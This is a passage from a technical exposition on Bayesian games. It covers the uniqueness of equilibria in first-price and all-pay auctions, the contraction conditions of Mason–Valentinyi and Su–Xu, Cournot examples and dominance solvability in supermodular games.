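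In the example, suppose both bidders always bid 3.5, and each also reports whether his type is low (below 1/2) or high (above 1/2). If the reports differ, the bidder who reported "high" wins. If they match, a coin toss decides the winner. A bidder's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Type | Report "low" | Report "high" | Bid just above 3.5 | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0 |
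| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |

Payoffs change linearly between these types, so types below 1/2 prefer to report "low", types above 1/2 prefer "high", and nobody wants to change his bid.

Bidders must have no incentive to misreport their types, which limits the choice of tie-breaking rule. Suppose both bidders bid 3 and the rule awards the object to whoever reports the higher type. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder of type 0 could report 1/2 and earn 0.5 instead of 0.

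This approach has drawbacks. The auctioneer needs a rule that suits the particular auction, and several rules may work. If the line between "low" and "high" is set at any c between 1/3 and 2/3, both bidders bidding 3 + c is a solution, so the price may be anywhere between 3.33 and 3.67. Reny and Zamir also note that applying the result to their auctions would give an equilibrium that may involve randomising, need not be monotone, and may no longer be an equilibrium under ordinary random tie-breaking.

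### All-pay auctions and contests

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid, even if they lose. Economists use it to model contests such as lobbying and arms races. Payoffs jump at ties here too, but the change in the payment rule can restore a pure equilibrium.

Suppose the bidders compete for the same object as in the last example, worth 5 + tᵢ − 4tⱼ, and type t bids 5t − 3t²/2, which rises from 0 to 3.5. If a bidder of type t bids like type z, he beats the types below z and earns

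(5 + t)z − 2z² − (5z − 3z²/2) = tz − z²/2 = t²/2 − (z − t)²/2.

This is largest at z = t, so the strategy is an equilibrium without ties. In a first-price auction, a bidder pays only when he wins, which happens with probability t, so he would have to bid 5 − 3t/2 to make the same expected payment. This bid falls with his type, so lower types would win.

*Winner's bliss* (2026) gives a general formula for symmetric bidders with independent signals. Let u(y, y) be the object's expected value to a bidder when his own signal and the highest rival signal are both y, and let g be the density of the highest rival signal. A bidder with signal x then bids

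β(x) = ∫₀ˣ u(y, y) g(y) dy.

In the example, g = 1 and u(y, y) = 5 − 3y, which gives the strategy above. The proposition assumes that the object is worth nothing to a bidder with signal 0, but the example works without this assumption.

When bidders differ, there is usually no such formula. Athey's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse and have independent private values, or if signals are independent and values depend positively on everyone's signals. Amann and Leininger (1996) prove in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* that a class of asymmetric all-pay auctions with private information has exactly one equilibrium. Athey describes their model as having two bidders and private values. In contests with only finitely many types, players generally randomise in equilibrium, as in Baranski and Goel's model.

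### When does a first-price auction have only one equilibrium?

#### Identical bidders

In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the only equilibrium is for each to bid half their value. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* and *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* (2022) both credit Chawla and Hartline (2013) with proving uniqueness for any number of bidders whose values are independent and identically distributed.

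One part of this result needs no density. Let F be a continuous distribution of values on [0,1], and suppose that two bidders use the same strictly increasing strategy. Type v then wins with probability F(v). Let U(v) be his expected payoff. Type v can copy the bid of type w, and type w can copy that of type v, so for v > w,

(v − w)F(w) ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)F(v).

Adding these inequalities over many small steps shows that U(v) is the integral of F from 0 to v, since U(0) = 0. The payoff also equals (v − b)F(v), so the bid must be

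b(v) = v − (1/F(v)) ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

For uniform values, this gives v − v/2 = v/2. With n bidders, F^(n−1) replaces F. The argument does not cover asymmetric equilibria, which need a separate proof.

The tie-breaking rule also matters for uniqueness. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) reports Chawla and Hartline's condition that a bidder's chance of winning must be strictly lower when he ties than when he wins outright. If every tied bidder received the object, everyone bidding 0 would be an equilibrium. If nobody received it after a tie and bids had an upper limit, everyone bidding the limit would be an equilibrium.

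#### Different bidders

When bidders' values have different distributions F₁, …, Fₙ, the usual method is to solve differential equations. Let φᵢ(b) be the value at which bidder i bids b. A bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability equal to the product of Fⱼ(φⱼ(b)) over his rivals j. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of his payoff to zero gives

Σ_{j≠i} d/db ln Fⱼ(φⱼ(b)) = 1/(φᵢ(b) − b).

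Lebrun (1999), in *First Price Auctions in the Asymmetric N Bidder Case*, shows that every equilibrium is essentially pure and that the inverse bid functions solve a system of this kind with boundary conditions. He then proves that an equilibrium exists. Unlike existence proofs based on single crossing, this method requires smoothness, because solving for the slope of φᵢ means dividing by the density of bidder i's values. Each distribution therefore needs a density that is bounded away from zero, except possibly near the lowest value.

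The equations rule out asymmetric equilibria for two bidders with the same distribution F. If φ₁(b) > φ₂(b) at some bid b, then ln F(φ₁) rises faster than ln F(φ₂), so the gap between them cannot close as b rises. But the gap must close, because both inverse bid functions reach the highest value at the same highest bid.

With different distributions, the difficulty is at the lowest bid, where φᵢ(b) − b is zero and the right-hand side is infinite. Lebrun proves uniqueness when the distributions have a mass point there, meaning that the lowest value has positive probability. A reserve price has a similar effect, because all types below it stay out. To see why a mass point helps, suppose that equilibrium A has a lower highest bid than equilibrium B. One can show that φᵢ(b) is then larger in A at every bid below A's highest, so 1/(φᵢ(b) − b) is smaller and the logarithm of the probability of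 winning rises more slowly in A. At A's highest bid, the probability of winning is 1 in A and less than 1 in B, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is above 1, and it grows as the bid falls. But with a mass point, both probabilities must approach the same positive number at the lowest bid, so the ratio must approach 1, which is a contradiction.

Without a mass point, both probabilities approach zero, and the ratio can stay above 1 without an immediate contradiction. *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium* (Lebrun 1999) covers this case when the distributions are strictly log-concave at the lowest acceptable bid, meaning that log F is strictly concave there. *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun 2006) uses a geometric argument and requires strict log-concavity only at the highest of the bidders' lowest possible values. The distributions F(v) = v^α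 satisfy this condition for every α > 0. Mason and Valentinyi instead use a contraction argument to prove uniqueness in an auction.

Some condition is necessary for uniqueness. *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* has an example with more than one equilibrium, in which one bidder always has the value 2 and always wins. To see how this can happen, suppose the other bidder's value v is uniform on [0,1]. If he bids v, the stronger bidder earns (2 − b)b on average from a bid b of at most 1, so her best bid is 1. If he bids 1 + v/2, she earns (2 − b) × 2(b − 1) on average from a bid between 1 and 1.5, so her best bid is 1.5. Both are equilibria, because the weaker bidder never wins and so loses nothing by bidding more than his value.

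*Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) proves that first-price auctions have only one monotone pure equilibrium when bidders are identical and risk-averse, with affiliated types and interdependent values.

#### A proof from deviations

Ahunbay and Bichler prove uniqueness for coarse correlated equilibria, a set that includes every Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A device randomly draws a bidding strategy for each player. After learning his value, but before seeing the bid the device recommends, each bidder chooses either to follow the device or to make a fixed bid. The outcome is an equilibrium if every type is willing to follow. If there is only one coarse correlated equilibrium in some class of strategies, there is therefore at most one Bayesian Nash equilibrium in that class. Coarse correlated equilibria also describe the long-run behaviour of no-regret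 learning algorithms, for which no fixed bid would have done better on average.

Their proof uses linear programming to find a weighted sum of the gains from deviating that measures the distance from the usual equilibrium. For two uniform values, a simple comparison of areas illustrates the idea. Suppose both bidders use the strictly increasing, continuous strategy λ, and type v considers bidding v/2 instead. His gain, divided by v, is

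λ⁻¹(v/2)/2 − v + λ(v),

where λ⁻¹(b) is the probability that the rival bids less than b. Adding this over all types from 0 to w gives

∫₀^{w/2} λ⁻¹(b) db + ∫₀^w λ(v) dv − w × w/2.

The second integral is the area under the graph of λ up to w, and the first is the area to the left of the graph up to height w/2. Together they cover a rectangle with sides w and w/2, so the total is never negative. It is zero only if λ(w) = w/2. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no type can gain on average, so the total must be zero for every w. The device can therefore recommend only λ(v) = v/2. This calculation does not require λ to have a derivative.

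Ahunbay and Bichler's general theorems assume that strategies are differentiable and the same for all bidders. Ahunbay and Bichler prove uniqueness in first-price and all-pay auctions when strategies are strictly increasing. If strategies may be flat over some values, uniqueness still holds in all-pay auctions under mild conditions on the distribution of values. Their proof for first-price auctions then requires F to be strictly concave, so that lower values are more likely than higher ones. The uniform distribution is only weakly concave, but their numerical results suggest that this is enough.

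Some restriction is needed because bidders can coordinate on low bids. Ahunbay and Bichler cite an example by Feldman and colleagues in which two bidders both value the object at 1. The device recommends the same random bid to both, which is at most b with probability 1/(e(1 − b)) for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e. Each bidder wins half the time and earns 1/e, about 0.37. A bidder who instead commits to a fixed bid b in this range also earns (1 − b)/(e(1 − b)) = 1/e. In the only Nash equilibrium, both bid 1 and earn nothing. When F is not concave, Ahunbay and Bichler construct similar equilibria with private values in which bidders with high values pool at low bids.

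## When does a contraction argument give exactly one equilibrium?

The theorems of Kakutani, Tarski, and Eilenberg and Montgomery show that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique. A contraction argument shows both. It applies when a change in the players' strategies always changes their best replies by a smaller amount. In 2007 Mason and Valentinyi found conditions for this in games with a continuum of types. Their conditions require neither complements nor concave payoffs. Roughly, a player's own type must affect his choice more than the other players' strategies do.

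### The Banach fixed-point theorem

A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

**Theorem (Banach, 1922).** Let X be a nonempty complete metric space with distance d, and let f map X to itself. If there is a number λ < 1 such that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ λ d(x, y) for all x and y, then f has exactly one fixed point. The sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), … converges to it for every x in X.

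Each step in this sequence is at most λ times as long as the step before, so the total length of the steps is finite and the sequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. If x and y are both fixed points, then d(x, y) = d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ λ d(x, y), which is possible only if x = y.

For example, in the investment game with crowding (k = 0.2 and b = −0.5), the best reply to the cutoff x is 0.7 − 0.5x, so any two cutoffs lead to best replies half as far apart. If both players start by always investing, repeated best replies give the cutoffs 0, 0.7, 0.35, 0.525 and 0.4375. These fall on alternate sides of 7/15, each half as far from it as the one before.

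### Two bounds on the gain from a higher action

To apply the theorem to strategies, we need a distance between them under which best replies contract. Let D(a, a′, t; s) be the expected gain of a player of type t from choosing a instead of a lower action a′ when the others use the strategies s. Mason and Valentinyi assume two bounds:

- **Own type.** For every a > a′, every t > t′ and all strategies s, including randomised ones, D(a, a′, t; s) − D(a, a′, t′; s) ≥ φ₁(a − a′)(t − t′), where φ₁ is positive.
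- **Others' strategies.** For all monotone strategies s and s′, |D(a, a′, t; s) − D(a, a′, t; s′)| ≤ φ₂(a − a′)d(s, s′).

The bound on own type is much stronger than Athey's single crossing condition, which applies only when the others use monotone strategies and sets no minimum rate at which the gain must rise. The stronger bound makes every best reply monotone, whatever strategies the others use, so in any equilibrium the set of types that randomise has probability zero. We can therefore consider only monotone strategies without missing any equilibria.

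With finitely many actions, the distance d between two strategies is the largest difference between their corresponding jump points. For example, the strategies with jump points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.35) are 0.1 apart. If there are several players, d is the largest of the players' distances. With an interval of actions, a strategy has a jump point for every action level, which is the type at which the strategy rises past that level, and d is the largest difference over all levels. The distance measures differences in types, not in actions. "Always choose 0.5" and "always choose 0.51" are therefore as far apart as two strategies can be, because for every type one is above 0.505 and the other is below it.

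**Theorem (Mason and Valentinyi).** Suppose types lie in intervals and have positive conditional densities, and that payoffs are bounded, measurable and upper semicontinuous in a player's own action. If both bounds hold and φ₂ < φ₁, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is in monotone pure strategies.

#### Two players and two actions

Suppose each player either invests or stays out, and let D(t; y) be the gain to type t from investing when the opponent's cutoff is y. Let x and x′ be the best replies to y and y′, and suppose x′ > x.

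1. Types just above x want to invest against y, so D(x; y) is at least 0. The gain rises with type at a rate of at least φ₁, so D(x′; y) is at least φ₁(x′ − x).
2. Types just below x′ want to stay out against y′, so D(x′; y′) is at most 0.
3. Moving the opponent's cutoff from y to y′ therefore lowers the gain of type x′ by at least φ₁(x′ − x). By the bound on others' strategies, it lowers the gain by at most φ₂|y′ − y|.

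Hence x′ − x ≤ (φ₂/φ₁)|y′ − y|. Best replies are a contraction with factor φ₂/φ₁, and Banach's theorem gives one equilibrium.

#### The general case

With more actions, let r and r′ be a player's best replies to s and s′. If r and r′ are a distance ℓ apart, then there is an action level such that one reply is above it and the other below it on an interval of types whose length is ℓ or arbitrarily close to ℓ. Suppose r is the higher reply on this interval.

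1. Take a type t′ near the bottom of this interval and a type t near the top. Let a be the action that r assigns to t′, and let a′ be the action that r′ assigns to t. Then a is above the level and a′ is below it.
2. Against s, type t′ likes a at least as much as a′. Type t therefore gains at least φ₁(a − a′)(t − t′) by choosing a instead of a′.
3. Against s′, a′ is a best action for type t, so he gains nothing by choosing a.
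4. The change from s to s′ thus lowers type t's gain by at least φ₁(a − a′)(t − t′). This can be at most φ₂(a − a′)d(s, s′), so t − t′ ≤ (φ₂/φ₁)d(s, s′).

Because t − t′ can be as close to ℓ as we like, ℓ is also at most (φ₂/φ₁)d(s, s′). The factor a − a′ cancels in the last step, so the argument works for finitely many actions or an interval of actions. Monotone strategies form a complete space under this distance if we ignore differences at single types, so Banach's theorem applies.

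### The investment game

Against an opponent with cutoff x, a player of type t gains t − k + b(1 − x) by investing. The gain rises one for one with t, so φ₁ = 1. A change in x changes the gain by |b| times as much, so φ₂ = |b|. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium whenever b lies between −1 and 1, whatever k is.

| b | k | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | (7/15, 7/15) |
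| 1 | 1 | (x, x) for every x from 0 to 1 |
| −1 | 0 | (x, 1 − x) for every x from 0 to 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.1 | (0.64, 0.64), (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1) |

When b is 1 or −1, best replies preserve distances instead of shrinking them, and there can be a continuum of equilibria. The inequality φ₂ < φ₁ therefore has to be strict.

When b = −1.5 and k = 0.1, the best reply to the cutoff x is 1.6 − 1.5x, or 1 if this exceeds 1. This game has three equilibria. In one, player 2 never invests and player 1 invests whenever his type is above 0.1. Player 2 then expects to lose 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 from crowding, so even her highest type stays out. The second swaps the players' roles, and in the third both use the cutoff 0.64. Complements can also produce several equilibria, as when k = 1.2 and b = 1.5.

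The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If b = 1.5 and k = 0.3, players with types above 0.3 invest whatever they expect others to do. A player of any type then expects a bonus of at least 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, which is more than the cost, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to invest.

### Conditions on payoffs and beliefs

The two bounds are about interim payoffs, which depend on strategies. Mason and Valentinyi also give conditions on payoffs and type distributions that imply them. Suppose there are two players with actions between 0 and 1. The conditions use five constants:

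| Constant | Meaning | Value in the investment game |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Lowest rate at which the gain from a higher action rises with the player's own type, for fixed types and actions of the other player | 1 |
| ω | Largest possible gain or loss from a higher action, per unit of own action | \|b\| |
| κ | Largest change in that gain when the other player's action rises by one unit | \|b\| |
| ι | How fast a player's beliefs about the other's type change with his own type | 0 |
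| ν | Highest density that a player's beliefs give to any type of the other player | 1 |

These constants need to hold only for types without a dominant action, meaning an action that is best whatever the other player does. In the investment game, those types lie within |b| of k and can gain or lose at most |b| by investing, so ω is |b|.

To define ι, let f(t₂ | t₁) be the density of player 2's type given player 1's. If player 1's type changes from t to t′, the density at t₂ changes by the proportion (f(t₂ | t′) − f(t₂ | t))/f(t₂ | t). The standard deviation of this proportion under type t's beliefs must be at most ι|t′ − t|. As t′ approaches t, the ratio of this standard deviation to |t′ − t| approaches the square root of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

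If δ > ιω + νκ, the theorem applies with φ₁ = δ − ιω and φ₂ = νκ. Raising a player's type directly raises the gain at a rate of at least δ. It also changes his beliefs, which can lower his expected gain at a rate of at most ιω, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the opponent's jump points move by at most d, then for each level of action, the types whose actions cross that level form a set of length at most d and probability at most νd. Her average action therefore changes by at most νd, and the player's gain by at most νκd.

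#### How spread out types must be

The constant ν measures how concentrated types are. Suppose k = 0.7 and b = 0.4 in the investment game, and types are uniform on an interval of width w centred on 0.5. Their density is 1/w, so there is one equilibrium, with cutoff 0.5, if 0.4/w is below 1, that is, if w is above 0.4. If w is below 0.4, everyone investing and nobody investing are also equilibria. For example, if types lie between 0.4 and 0.6, even the lowest type gains 0.1 by investing when the other player is certain to invest, and even the highest loses 0.1 by investing when the other is certain not to. A little private information therefore does not remove the multiple equilibria that exist when both types are known to be 0.5.

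#### Correlated types

Let types be uniform with joint density 1 + 0.2(2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1). Then ν = 1.2 and ι is about 0.23, so the condition becomes |b| < 0.70. Computing the two bounds directly relaxes this to |b| < 0.77, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality overstates how much a change in beliefs can matter. Replacing 0.2 with −0.2 makes the correlation negative and leaves both limits unchanged. Athey's results for affiliated types do not cover this case.

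Mason and Valentinyi's 2003 paper works this out for normally distributed types with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Their formula treats each player as if he met one randomly drawn member of a large population, whose action can change his gain from investing by at most b. All best replies are cutoffs if

bρ/√(1 − ρ²) < σ√(2π),

and only one cutoff can be an equilibrium if

b√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) < σ√(2π).

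With b = 1, both conditions hold when σ is above about 0.40 for independent types, 0.23 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.82 for a correlation of 0.9. When the correlation is high, the condition on cutoffs is the one that fails, because a player's type is then so informative about the others that he might respond to a non-monotone strategy with another non-monotone strategy. In global games, where players observe an underlying state with very little noise, uniqueness relies on complements instead. *A contraction principle for finite global games* (Mathevet, 2010) shows that best replies are a contraction there too.

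The 2003 paper describes the gain as depending on the share of the population that invests, but its formula does not cover this case. Suppose that types are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and σ = 1, and that a player of type t gains t + 0.1 from investing if more than half of the population invests and t − 0.1 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for types above −0.1 to invest, because 54% of the population then invests. It is also an equilibrium for types above 0.1 to invest, because 46% then invests. There are two equilibria even though other players' choices change the gain by only 0.2. Replacing the jump with a continuous function that rises steeply enough around one half gives the same result.

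#### Several rivals

The 2007 paper also states the condition δ > ιω + νκ for any number of players, and here it is too weak. Suppose that three players have independent types, uniform on [0,1], and that investing pays t − 1.1, plus 0.9 if at least one of the others invests. Then δ = 1, ι = 0, ν = 1 and κ = 0.9, so the condition holds. If the others use the cutoff x, at least one of them invests with probability 1 − x², so an interior equilibrium requires

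x − 1.1 + 0.9(1 − x²) = 0.

This has the solutions 0.262 and 0.850, and nobody investing is a third equilibrium.

The proof counts only the rival whose strategy changes most, but the effects of different rivals add up. If each rival's action can change the gain by κ per unit, the condition for n players is δ > ιω + (n − 1)νκ. In the example the right-hand side is 1.8. The theorem with φ₁ and φ₂ is unaffected, because it bounds the combined effect of all the rivals.

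#### When own type matters only through others

Mason and Valentinyi's first application is a model of people searching for trading partners. If we take the value of a match to be t, a player of type t who chooses effort a₁ when the other chooses a₂ gets t·a₁(1 + a₂) minus the cost of his effort. The 1 is essential because it lets a player find a partner even if nobody else is searching. If the payoff were t·a₁a₂ − 0.16a₁, a higher type would have no extra reason to search when the other player does not, and φ₁ would be 0. With uniform types and efforts of 0 or 1, the cutoffs 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would all be equilibria.

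### The version for auctions

Payoffs in an auction jump, so κ and ω have no finite values. Mason and Valentinyi deal with this by restricting strategies in advance. For some K ≥ 1, each player may use only strategies in which bids rise with type at a rate between 1/K and K. Ties then have probability zero. Their condition for one equilibrium within this set is

ην̲/K > τK + (K + ω)ν̄.

Here η is the lowest rate at which the value of winning rises with a player's type, and ω is an upper bound on how much that value depends on his own bid. The constants ν̲ and ν̄ are the lowest and highest densities in his beliefs, and τ is an upper bound on how fast those densities change with his type.

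The condition is very hard to meet. In a first-price auction with private values, η and ω are both 1, so the left-hand side is at most ν̲ and the right-hand side is at least 2ν̄. The condition therefore never holds. For two bidders with uniform values, the equilibrium bid is half the value, which requires K to be at least 2, and the condition would then require 0.5 > 3.

An all-pay auction is more favourable, because a player's bid does not affect the value of winning and ω can be 0. With two bidders and independent uniform types, the condition becomes η > K². But in equilibrium the bid of the highest type rises at a rate of at least η, so K must be at least η. Since K is also at least 1, K² ≥ K ≥ η, and the condition fails again.

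The proof also has a gap. The gain from raising a bid depends on how many rival types bid just above it, and this can differ greatly between two strategies with almost the same jump points. Suppose a rival who bids her type changes her strategy so that her bids rise half as fast between types 0.5 and 0.501 and one and a half times as fast between 0.501 and 0.502. No jump point moves by more than 0.0005, but the probability that she bids between 0.5 and 0.5005 doubles. No fixed φ₂ can cover such changes, so the theorem does not show that an auction has only one equilibrium, even within the restricted set. Mason and Valentinyi describe their result for auctions as weaker than the one for continuous games and call the restriction on strategies their most awkward assumption.

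### Firms that choose quantities

The theorem does apply to Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities. Suppose two firms have constant marginal costs, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the price is α − β(a₁ + a₂). If a firm with marginal cost c produces a instead of a′, its gain is

(a − a′)(α − c − β(a + a′) − βa₂).

Let a firm's type be −c, so that higher types have lower costs. The gain per unit of output rises one for one with the type, so φ₁ = 1. No firm wants to produce more than α/(2β), the output of a monopolist without costs. If the rival's jump points move by d, its expected output therefore changes by at most νdα/(2β). Multiplying by β and dividing by d gives φ₂ = να/2, so there is one equilibrium if να < 2.

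For example, if costs are uniform on [0,1], α = 1.5 and β = 1, then φ₂ is 0.75. In the only equilibrium, a firm with cost c produces 7/12 − c/2.

Mason and Valentinyi state a different condition, 1 > 2βν, for any number of firms, but the factor 2 does not follow from their theorem. They also set κ = β, which is correct only if the rivals' total output can vary by at most 1. The condition cannot be right in general, because β depends on the unit of output. Measuring output in kilograms instead of tonnes divides β by 1,000 but does not change the number of equilibria. In their example, the logarithm of cost is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ν is lowest at σ = 1, where it is about 0.66. At σ = 1, the condition να < 2 holds for two firms if α is below about 3.04.

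Even this condition is stronger than necessary for this game. A firm's profit is concave in its own output, and its best output is (α − c − βm)/(2β), or 0 if this is negative, where m is the rival's expected output. A change in m therefore changes the firm's expected output by at most half as much, so best replies are a contraction for every distribution of costs, however concentrated.

### Concave payoffs

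Su and Xu develop this approach for games where payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in a player's own action. Two constants matter:

- σᵢ is the lowest rate at which player i's marginal payoff falls as his own action rises.
- τᵢⱼ is the most that player i's marginal payoff can change when player j's action changes by one unit.

If a change in the other players' strategies shifts player i's expected marginal payoff at his old best action by e, his best action moves by at most e/σᵢ. Player j's influence on player i is therefore at most τᵢⱼ/σᵢ.

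**Theorem (Su and Xu).** Let M be the matrix with entries τᵢⱼ/σᵢ for i ≠ j and zeros on the diagonal. If every eigenvalue of M is below 1 in absolute value, the game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium.

The condition on M means that a change in strategies shrinks as it passes from player to player. With two players, the condition is τ₁₂τ₂₁ < σ₁σ₂. If player 2 affects player 1's marginal payoff by 2 per unit, player 1 affects player 2's by 0.4, and both σs are 1, a change shrinks to 0.8 times its size each time it passes from one player to the other and back. Su and Xu prove the contraction by suitably weighting each player's strategy in the distance. By the same idea, the investment game with bonuses b₁ and b₂ for the two players has exactly one equilibrium whenever |b₁b₂| < 1, even if one of the bonuses is larger than 1.

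Su and Xu measure the distance between strategies by the difference in actions, and use concavity to limit how far each type's best action moves. Mason and Valentinyi measure it by the difference in jump points, and use sensitivity to one's own type to limit how many types switch. In the game where two farmers draw water from a well, each bound gives a contraction with factor 1/2. If the farmers' types all lay between 0.5 and 0.6, the density would be 10, and only the concavity bound would give a contraction. If the farmers could draw only multiples of 0.1, Su and Xu's concavity condition would not apply, but the jump-point argument would still give the factor 1/2 for types uniform on [0,1].

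#### Shared signals

The concavity argument compares best actions separately for each type, and an average of the rivals' changes cannot exceed the largest change, whatever the type believes. The argument does not need types to be atomless or to have a joint density. Su and Xu assume that the prior gives positive probability to every region of type profiles, which excludes signals that two players both observe exactly. But the contraction step does not use this assumption.

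The argument therefore gives an answer to Stinchcombe's question about firms that observe the same input prices, at least when payoffs are concave enough. Su and Xu consider three firms, where a firm of type t that produces a has cost ta + ca²/2 and the price is α − β(a₁ + a₂ + a₃). Then σ is 2β + c, each τ is β, and the largest eigenvalue of M is 2β/(2β + c), which is below 1 whenever c is positive. The game then has exactly one pure equilibrium, even if all three firms see the same price of steel. The method of reversing the order of one player's actions works only for two firms.

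#### Continuity and monotonicity

Su and Xu require payoffs to be differentiable in a player's own action but not in types. Together with the condition on M, their assumptions guarantee a unique measurable equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are also continuous if the probability a player assigns to each set of rival types varies continuously with his own type.

If marginal payoffs are bounded, and both they and the player's beliefs change at a limited rate with his type, then his equilibrium actions also change at a limited rate. Guo, Xu and Zhang had derived a weaker result, that the difference between two types' actions is at most proportional to the square root of the difference between the types. For types 0.01 apart, that bound is a multiple of 0.1 instead of 0.01. They used a growth condition, under which a player's payoff falls at least in proportion to the square of the distance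 from his best action. Su and Xu use the same strong concavity but work directly with the first-order condition.

They also prove that the unique equilibrium is monotone, under single crossing conditions that include a form of strategic complementarity. This result doesn't need complementarity when best replies are a contraction. If best replies to monotone strategies are also monotone, repeated best replies from any monotone starting point converge to the unique equilibrium, which is therefore monotone. This covers the Cournot example, where firms with lower costs produce more even though quantities are substitutes.

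#### A different uniqueness condition

Su and Xu compare their condition with one by Takashi Ui, which applies to differentiable payoffs. Ui requires the matrix showing how each player's marginal payoff changes with each player's action to be negative definite. With two players and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, this means that the average of the two cross-effects must lie between −1 and 1. In the example with cross-effects of 2 and 0.4 in the same direction, the average is 1.2, so Ui's condition fails while the contraction condition holds. With cross-effects of 2 and −2, the average is 0, so Ui's condition holds, but the contraction argument fails because it ignores signs.

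With linear demand and constant marginal costs, Ui's condition holds for any number n of Cournot firms. The contraction condition fails with three or more firms, because the largest eigenvalue of M is (n − 1)/2.

### How much the equilibrium moves when the game changes

A contraction also limits how sensitive the equilibrium is to mistakes in the model. Suppose a change in the game moves every best reply by at most e, and the best-reply map in the new game is a contraction with factor λ. If the old and new equilibria are a distance z apart, then z ≤ e + λz, so z ≤ e/(1 − λ). In the investment game with b = 0.4, cutting k from 0.6 to 0.5 moves every best-reply cutoff by at most 0.1. The equilibrium cutoff can therefore move by at most 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and it moves by exactly this amount.

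Su and Xu apply this reasoning to changes in the distribution of types, which analysts often have to estimate from data. They measure a change in a player's beliefs by the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the old beliefs into the new ones. If rivals' types do not directly affect a player's marginal payoff, a change in beliefs matters only because different rival types take different actions. The player's best action then changes by at most the product of the Kantorovich distance, the rate at which rivals' actions change with their types, and τ/σ.

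Consider two Cournot firms with price 2 − a₁ − a₂ and cost ta + a²/2, where t is uniform on [0,1]. If types are independent, a firm of type t produces 13/24 − t/3. Suppose instead that the joint density is 1 + 0.5(2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1), so that firms tend to have similar costs. The beliefs of the lowest and highest types change most, by a Kantorovich distance of 1/12. Here τ = 1, σ = 3 and λ = 1/3, and output falls with type at the rate 1/3. The direct effect is at most 1/12 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.009. Dividing by 1 − 1/3 shows that no type's output changes by more than about 0.014. The largest change is about 0.009, by Su and Xu's explicit formula for this game. The lowest-cost firm produces about 0.533 instead of 0.542 because it now expects its rival to have lower costs and produce more.

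The bound depends on the type whose beliefs change most. Su and Xu also show that, if the distribution of each player's own type stays the same, the root-mean-square change over types is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two joint distributions are. If a small share ε of the data comes from a different distribution, the equilibrium changes by at most an amount roughly proportional to ε. All these results assume that types lie in bounded sets, and Su and Xu leave open whether they extend to unbounded ones.

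## When does ordering alone give exactly one equilibrium?

The contraction argument works when the other players' strategies matter less than a player's own type. With strategic complements, a game can have exactly one equilibrium even when the other players' strategies matter more. For example, in the investment game with k = 0.3 and b = 1.5, the contraction condition fails, but the only equilibrium is for everyone to invest. Players can find this equilibrium by ruling out bad choices from above and below until one strategy remains.

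### The extreme equilibria as bounds

An action is strictly dominated for a type if some other action gives that type a higher expected payoff whatever strategies the other players use. Rational players avoid such actions. If everyone knows this, further actions may become dominated and can be eliminated in turn.

**Theorem (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990).** In a supermodular game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, every strategy that survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies lies between the least and greatest equilibria.

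To see why, let f(x, y) be a player's payoff from x when the others choose y. Let T be the others' highest choice, and let g be the player's greatest best reply to T. If x is not at most g, then x ∨ g is higher than g, so it is not a best reply to T. For every y,

f(x, y) − f(x ∧ g, y) ≤ f(x, T) − f(x ∧ g, T) ≤ f(x ∨ g, T) − f(g, T) < 0.

The first inequality follows from increasing differences and the second from supermodularity. So x ∧ g is better than x whatever the others do, and the player can rule out every choice that is not at most g. Repeating the step with the new upper limits gives the falling sequence that leads to the greatest equilibrium. The same argument from below leads to the least equilibrium.

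Elimination never removes an equilibrium, because each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to strategies that also survive. The least and greatest equilibria are therefore exact bounds on the surviving strategies. If they coincide, only one strategy profile survives, and the game is called dominance solvable. Players can then find the equilibrium by reasoning alone, without first expecting one another to play it.

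Vives and Vravosinos note that repeated best replies from any starting point then converge to the unique equilibrium. They also note that the extreme equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are symmetric, so the game has one equilibrium if it has only one symmetric equilibrium. In the investment game with a positive bonus, we need only count the solutions of x = β(x). Counting only symmetric equilibria is not enough with crowding. The earlier game with b = −1.5 and k = 0.1 has three equilibria, only one of which is symmetric.

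#### Large games

Balbus and colleagues prove a version for games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the others. Their model specifies each player's beliefs about the state of the world and about other players' beliefs, and does not assume a common prior. Under a procedure called interim correlated rationalizability, a player keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some belief under which nobody uses an eliminated action. That belief may correlate the others' actions with the state in any way.

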